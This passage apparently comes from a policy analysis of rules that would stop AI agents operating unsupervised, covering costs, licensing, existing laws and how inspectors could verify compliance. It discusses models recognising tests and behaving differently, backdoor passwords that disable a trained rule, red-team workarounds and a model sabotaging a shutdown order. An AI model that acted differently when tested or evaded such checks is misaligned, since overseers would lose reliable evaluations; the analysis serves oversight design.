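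The approval-time calculation also supports Anthropic's objection. Approving all 200 calls takes about a hundred times as long as approving the two irreversible ones, and tired reviewers may not catch much more. This is a reason to avoid requiring approval for every call, but it doesn't justify leaving agents unsupervised. Anthropic's alternative needs a person who is able to intervene, and at least 27 per cent of the calls in its sample appeared to have no human involved.

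People who want to delay advanced AI can object to counting forgone automation as a loss. If researchers don't understand how capable agents work, the rule is meant to make companies run fewer of them for a time. A rule that prevented no valuable automation would probably not delay much. Scher and colleagues, for example, accept restrictions that could last decades because they think the alternative could be catastrophic. On this view, society can still have the benefits of automation once the systems are safe.

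This argument is strong for capable agents that carry out long plans, but weak for software that sends meeting reminders. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would leave current applications available. A rule meant to gain time could therefore apply only to the most capable models and let older ones run unattended. Much of the automation that a broader rule would forbid could then continue, because routine monitoring rarely needs the newest model.

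For the automation that does carry the risk, the disagreement comes down to whether

*r* × *p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the yearly probability of a disaster from unattended agents, *H* is the harm it would do, *r* is the share of that risk the rule removes, and *C* is the yearly cost of all three parts. Suppose the rule costs $10 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster. It is then worth having if the yearly probability is above 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable value for *p*. The calculation does show why a weak rule is hard to justify. If customers could easily evade it and *r* fell to a hundredth, the probability would have to be above 10 per cent.

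### Customers who move elsewhere

Customers can also avoid the rule by changing providers. The OpenCode team turned to ChatGPT subscriptions after Anthropic blocked its Claude login. A company that wanted to run agents overnight could switch just as easily, or use an open-weight model a few months behind the best closed ones.

When customers switch to another provider, the rule does less harm but also less good. Suppose a provider stops 100 unattended tasks, and customers abandon 60 and move 40 to another provider. The customers lose the value of only 60 tasks, plus whatever they lose by using a different model for the other 40. Unattended work also falls by only 60 tasks, although the provider's own records would show a fall of 100.

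Because switching providers takes effort, customers will probably move the tasks that gain most from running unattended, which may include the longest and most ambitious ones. If the new provider keeps poorer logs or has weaker safeguards against harmful content, those tasks could become more dangerous. A rule that covered every major provider would prevent much of this, though customers could still run models themselves.

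### Exemptions and licences

A provider could keep some of these customers by exempting users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI's Daybreak programme already does this for cybersecurity. According to The Next Web, the Daybreak Blue tier offers general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level cyber safeguards, for work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. For authorised security testing, Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer high-risk requests. Axios reports that companies such as IBM and Cisco can build the models into their own security products, so the exemption can also benefit customers OpenAI has not checked itself.

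A similar licence could let a hospital's IT department run monitoring agents overnight. The licence could list the permitted tools, cap spending and require the hospital to keep logs. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose could provide evidence that each agent stays within its permitted level of autonomy.

Licensing would be harder for autonomy than for cybersecurity because people in every industry use unattended agents. If 100,000 businesses applied and each review took one working day, the total would be about 450 person-years. Large companies could manage the application, but a small shop or a disabled person who relies on an agent might give up on applying.

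Standard exemptions would avoid most of those reviews. For example, a provider could let any agent send meeting reminders if the agent can use only a calendar and a fixed message template. The provider could easily enforce this limit if it ran both tools, but if the customer ran them, an agent could pass off other work as meeting reminders.

A licence for unattended use would need to restrict what the agent can access as well as who may run it, because checking who the user is doesn't make the agent safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, which had a legitimate reason to run them and far more expertise than most licence holders would have.

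## Testing compliance under a law or treaty

The sixth premise is that outsiders can check whether a limit on autonomous use is in place and works. A developer's assurance would not satisfy a careful regulator, let alone a rival state. The wording of the duty in the law or treaty determines what an inspector has to check.

### Behaviour, process or outcome

A rule about *behaviour* would require the system to stop when a session becomes autonomous. Inspectors would have to run test sessions and then confirm that the system they tested is the one customers receive.

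A rule about process would require the developer to train the model to refuse to operate autonomously, test whether it does, and keep records. Inspectors could easily check compliance by reading the records and interviewing staff. But a developer could complete every required step and still release a model that keeps operating without supervision.

A rule about *outcomes* might allow no more than 1 per cent of sessions to run autonomously. This is closest to what supporters of a limit want, but someone would have to count real sessions. Anthropic could only estimate human involvement in its API traffic and could not reliably link requests into sessions. A regulator could visit a random sample of customers and compare the provider's logs with records of who was at work. Even then, a customer could improve the figures by splitting one long session into 100 short ones.

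A rule about how the system behaves is probably the best basis for enforcement, because inspectors can test the system directly. Process records would help them explain a failed test, and by visiting customers they would learn whether the rule was reducing unattended use.

### What the law requires in 2026

As of autumn 2026, no statute or bill appears to require that AI models refuse to operate autonomously. Existing laws and proposals call for human oversight, risk assessments, incident reports or a way to shut a system down.

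The AI Kill Switch Act, described earlier, has a fairly similar purpose. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would apply to companies that offer outside users a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from that system. These companies would need to be able to stop a model from processing new requests, cut off users, disable particular abilities or shut the model down.

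The Department of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order if, for example, a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, or its unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials could check compliance through audits, operational data and on-site inspections.

As Anadolu describes the bill, it would not cover an agent that reorders printer paper overnight. It might also leave out a research model that a company runs only internally, because such a model has no outside users and earns no revenue.

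A kill switch is much easier to test than autonomy refusal. An inspector can order a shutdown drill and time how long the model keeps answering. But the inspector would learn almost nothing from one drill about whether a model stops by itself in thousands of different sessions.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate in September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul worried that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) cites Representative Ted Lieu as saying that American AI companies currently have no legal duty to keep a shutdown mechanism.

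President Trump signed an executive order in June that allows federal officials to assess the national security risks of the most advanced AI systems before release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. Officials could add an autonomy test to that assessment.

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, catastrophic risks include mass harm from a model that carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft, without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it, but they choose the measures. If a developer included autonomy refusal in its framework, the state could penalise the developer for not implementing it.

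In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to let a person intervene, but not to stop when nobody intervenes. It has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which amounts to an approval gate for one kind of decision. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also test them and reduce serious risks, but the Act does not require them to do this by making the models refuse to operate autonomously.

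A 2025 Illinois law bars licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions independently, or from using an AI-generated treatment plan that they have not reviewed and approved. The duty falls on people and businesses, so the software does not have to detect whether a therapist is present. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, require security assessments and algorithm registration for services offered to the public that could influence opinion, but do not require these services to stop when supervision ends.

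### A test protocol

Suppose a regulator adopted the working definition given earlier, with *k* set at ten. A test could have six parts.

1. Inspectors write matched pairs of sessions, like those described earlier for training, including some in which the system should finish both versions. In the supervised version, a paid tester sits at a live display and approves actions. In the unsupervised version, a program sends the instructions and nobody can intervene.
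2. They run each pair in the provider's own client, in a popular open-source scaffold, and in at least two scaffolds that they built themselves and never showed the developer.
3. They vary the length of the runs. The point at which the agent should stop sometimes comes after a dozen actions and sometimes after several hundred, when the scaffold has already shortened the history.
4. A separate team gets a fixed budget, perhaps 100 hours, to keep an unsupervised agent running by any means open to a customer. The team may lie to the model, automate approvals or split the task.
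5. Inspectors repeat a smaller version of the test after every change to the weights, the system prompt or the server's rules.
6. They report a separate false-refusal score, which is the share of supervised sessions that the system wrongly stopped.

A model passes only if it stops before taking the prohibited action. A purchasing agent that places an unapproved order and then declines to continue has failed.

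The matched pairs also help distinguish refusal from inability, which the tests for Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates could not do. If the agent finishes the supervised version but stops in the unsupervised one, inability is a much less likely explanation.

Inspectors need both scores because a system that always stops would never miss an autonomous session. The two scores can also reveal whether the system has any information about supervision. Suppose it receives exactly the same input in both versions and stops in a share *s* of sessions. It then misses 1 − *s* of the unsupervised sessions and wrongly stops *s* of the supervised ones, so its two error rates always add up to

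(1 − *s*) + *s* = 1,

or 100 per cent. A total well below that means the system is using some difference between the versions. The difference should be a genuine one, such as a verified approval. If the test program always wrote in stiff, identical sentences while the human testers made typing errors, a model could score well by recognising the program's style, and a customer could defeat it by changing that style.

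### How many sessions are enough

Suppose a system stops correctly in all *n* unsupervised test sessions. If its true failure rate is *p* and the sessions are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Sessions without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million unattended sessions at that rate |
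|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | About 10 |

The 300 sessions in the earlier example would be practical to run, but they could not rule out thousands of failures a day at a large provider. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 would be more reassuring, but it would take 300,000 sessions. If each session took 50 minutes, the test would take 250,000 hours, or more than ten days with 1,000 agents running at once. The inspectors would also have to start again whenever a failure led the developer to change the system.

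A test with one failure still limits how high the true failure rate could be, but less tightly than a test with none. With one failure in 300 sessions, the true rate could be as high as 1.6 per cent. To show a rate below 1 per cent, an inspector would need about 470 sessions with no second failure.

An overall failure rate can also hide a higher rate under particular conditions. If inspectors run 300 sessions without a failure, spread evenly over four scaffolds and five kinds of task, each of the 20 combinations gets only 15 sessions. The failure rate in any one of them could still be as high as 18 per cent. Running 300 sessions for each combination would take 6,000 in total.

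Repeated sessions may not be independent either. If inspectors wrote 30 tasks and ran each one ten times, the system might behave almost identically in all ten runs of a task. In the worst case, the 300 sessions would provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 1 to 9.5 per cent. Inspectors therefore learn more from new tasks than from extra runs of old ones.

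The false-refusal score needs a similar allowance for chance. If the system wrongly stopped 15 of 300 supervised sessions, the best estimate would be 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 3 and 8 per cent.

Inspectors cannot establish the limits of what a determined customer can do by running more ordinary trials. These trials sample only the sessions that inspectors thought to write, whereas an attacker searches for one input that works and then uses it every time. Inspectors should therefore report how many hours the adversarial team needed to find a reliable workaround, and whether an unskilled person could then use it. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of biological safeguards, the time needed to find one ranged from minutes to hours.

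### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. That assumption may be false if the model can recognise that an interaction is a test, an ability called *evaluation awareness*.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. It showed models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asked questions such as whether the interaction came from an evaluation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the AUC scale described earlier, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and each company's newest model in the study did better than its older ones.

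Li and colleagues built on a 2025 benchmark by Joe Needham and colleagues, whose top scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent sessions. The two studies used different records and questions, so their scores don't show a trend. The higher score for agent sessions matters here because an autonomy test consists mostly of them.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores reflect what a model can recognise when prompted. A model may not use this ability during a task. Their records of real use also came from public sources, so they may differ from any provider's actual traffic.

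Some models recognise tests unprompted. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the company describes significant rates of such awareness and notes that the model does not always put it into words. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic also analysed Claude Mythos Preview's internal activations and found signs of this awareness in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

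Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more often and got inflated safety scores. Those studies show only a correlation, but other researchers changed how often models complied with harmful requests by directly altering the relevant internal activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and even the direction of such effects varied between models. It also cites an experiment in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, so the remarks may matter less than the underlying recognition.

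Uncertainty about whether a model behaves differently when tested can be enough to keep inspectors from reaching a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested that the results were unreliable.

A simple example shows the possible size of the error. Suppose a model fails to stop in 0.1 per cent of the unsupervised sessions that it takes for tests and in 10 per cent of the others. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 20 per cent of real sessions for tests, its failure rate is

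0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 2.1% in the test, and

0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 10% ≈ 8.0% in real use.

The true rate would be 8 per cent, almost four times the measured rate of 2.1 per cent. More test sessions would make the measured rate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true one.

Autonomy refusal is especially hard to test when a model can recognise tests, because the correct response depends on who is watching. A model that recognises a test has evidence that evaluators are watching, so it could reasonably treat the session as supervised and continue. It could also stop because it expects the test to reward stopping. Neither response would show what the model does in an unattended warehouse at night.

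Some signs of a test are also signs of an unsupervised session. Li and colleagues dropped one of Needham's questions because it was based on the assumption that real use always involves a human user, and so misclassified traffic from automated systems such as email sorters. A model that made the same assumption might mistake every unsupervised agent session for a test.

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to counter its awareness of being tested, whether or not the model states that awareness. With that access, inspectors could suppress the activations associated with tests and see whether the model still stopped. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took a simpler precaution in *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*. When they tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, they also examined whether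 the models could distinguish tests from real use.

Real sessions would provide better evidence because the model would have no artificial test to recognise. A regulator could recruit businesses that agree to keep accurate records of when someone was supervising their agents, then compare those records with when the agents stopped. However, the results would cover only honest businesses, and inspectors would see some of their private work.

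Evaluation awareness does not affect a counter on the provider's server, because the counter follows the same rule in every session. That is another reason to put as much of the limit as possible outside the model. But a dishonest company could still write software that behaves differently during inspections, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. The cars' software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

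### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

A developer could also pass the test with one model and sell another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a technical check for this.

1. The developer runs the model inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a chip that runs only approved code.
2. During the inspection, the chip computes a hash of the weights and the code that runs them, and signs it with a secret key.
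3. The chips that serve customers produce signed hashes in the same way.
4. The inspector compares the hashes. If they match and nobody has tampered with the chips, the model is the same.

With this method, the inspector never needs a copy of the weights. Scher and Thiergart considered it nearly solved in principle, but one to four years from being ready. In 2024, NVIDIA's version on its H100 chips worked with only one chip at a time, and NVIDIA had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. Large models need several chips, and a state that wanted to cheat would have physical access to all of them.

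A hash also changes completely if the developer changes a single number in the weights, so it can show that two models are identical but not that they are nearly identical. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure audit trails that record every change, so that an inspector could confirm that a new version differs only slightly from the one that passed. A small change might be enough to remove a model's refusal to operate autonomously, so even a minor update would need some retesting.

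The hash would have to cover the system prompt, the gate's rules, the value of *k* and the list of exempt accounts, as well as the model. If the server enforces the limit, the company could raise *k* from 10 to 10,000 without changing the model's weights.

A cheaper check needs no special chips. Inspectors could open ordinary accounts, without telling the company, and repeat some of the tests. Suppose the approved system fails in 0.1 per cent of unsupervised sessions, and the company instead serves one that fails in 5 per cent. Sixty anonymous sessions would reveal at least one failure with probability

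1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

The approved system would also fail at least once in about 6 per cent of such checks, so a single failure would justify a closer inspection but not a fine. This method would miss a subtle change, but it tests the service customers receive.

### Checking another country's models

Under a treaty, the developer may be a government, or have a government's help, and may be willing to spend heavily on cheating. Thiergart and Scher, who later co-wrote the draft treaty discussed above, consider whether states could agree on a *behaviour specification*, a shared set of rules that each side trains its models to follow. One rule might be that a model refuses to help anyone violate an international agreement, and another could be a limit on autonomy.

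Scher and Thiergart think such a specification could be cheap enough to be worth having even if it isn't robust. Developers already train models to follow written rules, so adding one more would cost little. But they estimate that a dependable version would take between one year and perhaps 100 to develop. Jailbreaks are one obstacle. A state could also fine-tune the rule away or train in a backdoor, such as a secret password that makes the model ignore the rule. Inspectors could then run 300,000 trials and find no violations because they never typed the password.

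Scher and Thiergart propose inspecting the training as well as the finished model. The developer would hand over a full record of the training run, and a verifier would repeat parts of the run to confirm that the record is genuine. The verifier would then check the record to see whether the developer trained on the agreed rule and to look for obvious signs of a backdoor. Both sides would need a data centre that they trust not to leak the developer's secrets.

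Random checks could easily miss a small change. If the record has 1,000 segments and the developer falsified one, a verifier who repeats 50 has a 5 per cent chance of choosing it. Developers usually train refusals near the end, in a stage that takes far less computing power than the main training, so a verifier could repeat all of that stage. The verifier could then detect any later training by comparing the hash of the last recorded model with that of the model in service.

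Scher and Thiergart point out that developers can train a model only once to follow a permanent ban on making biological weapons, but the terms of a treaty may change. After each change, every country that relied on training would have to prove again that it had trained its models on the agreed rule.

Scher and Thiergart also propose *inference classifiers*, filters that one country writes and another has to run on its models' inputs and outputs. The filter would return only a short verdict, such as "permitted" or "not permitted", so it could not leak much private data. They estimate it would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of running the model. Proving that every request passes through the filter would be harder.

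Such a filter could miss most forbidden requests and still be useful, because a serious violation would take many requests and one detection would be enough to start an investigation. If the filter had only a 1 per cent chance of catching each forbidden request, independently of the others, its chance of catching at least one of 1,000 would be over 99.99 per cent. But at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a million legitimate requests would produce 1,000 cases for international inspectors to examine, some of them containing private or secret work. An autonomy filter would probably do worse than these rates, for the same reason as the classifiers discussed earlier.

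*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy agents that follow instructions unless an action would breach a designated treaty. The agents would read and apply the treaty's text themselves, so states could make partly self-enforcing commitments. The article presents this as a way around a common obstacle to security agreements, the risk that close monitoring will expose a country's secrets.

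The article makes its claim conditional on solving the technical and legal problems. Even if agents could interpret treaties well, each state would still need proof that the other's agents were treaty-following, which would require many of the inspections just described. Under an autonomy treaty, the agents would also need reliable evidence that they were being supervised, which a treaty's text cannot supply.

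*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier has to confirm both that a state's declared computing follows the rules and that the state is not doing undeclared large-scale computing. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a state would have to defeat several to cheat. The table adds what each layer might reveal about an autonomy limit.

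| Layer | How it works | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Whether the approved model and server rules were in use |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with declared work | Whether a cluster ran anything else |
| Analog sensors | Instruments measure power use and similar signals to account for all computing | Large amounts of undeclared work |
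| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | An unrestricted copy in secret use |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Unrecorded exemptions |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information by their own means | Hidden data centres or projects |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system, but the three technical layers need much more research and testing before they would withstand a determined state. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology and could start sooner. They would suit an autonomy limit fairly well, because an engineer would probably know if her team were running unrestricted agents overnight. However, a state can weaken them by keeping a project small and choosing loyal staff.

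The sensors would be much less useful for telling supervised from unsupervised work. Scher and Thiergart expect a model answering questions about sports to look almost the same, in measures such as power use, as one answering questions about cybersecurity. An agent with a supervisor would probably also look much like an agent without one.

Compliance is also harder to test at small scale. Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, which exempts smaller users. That threshold suits the training of a frontier model or a service with millions of users, but Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that around ten chips could hold one copy of some of the best models. A state could therefore obey every rule in its large data centres while running a few unrestricted agents on chips that inspectors weren't counting. Anyone with open weights could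 also run such agents.
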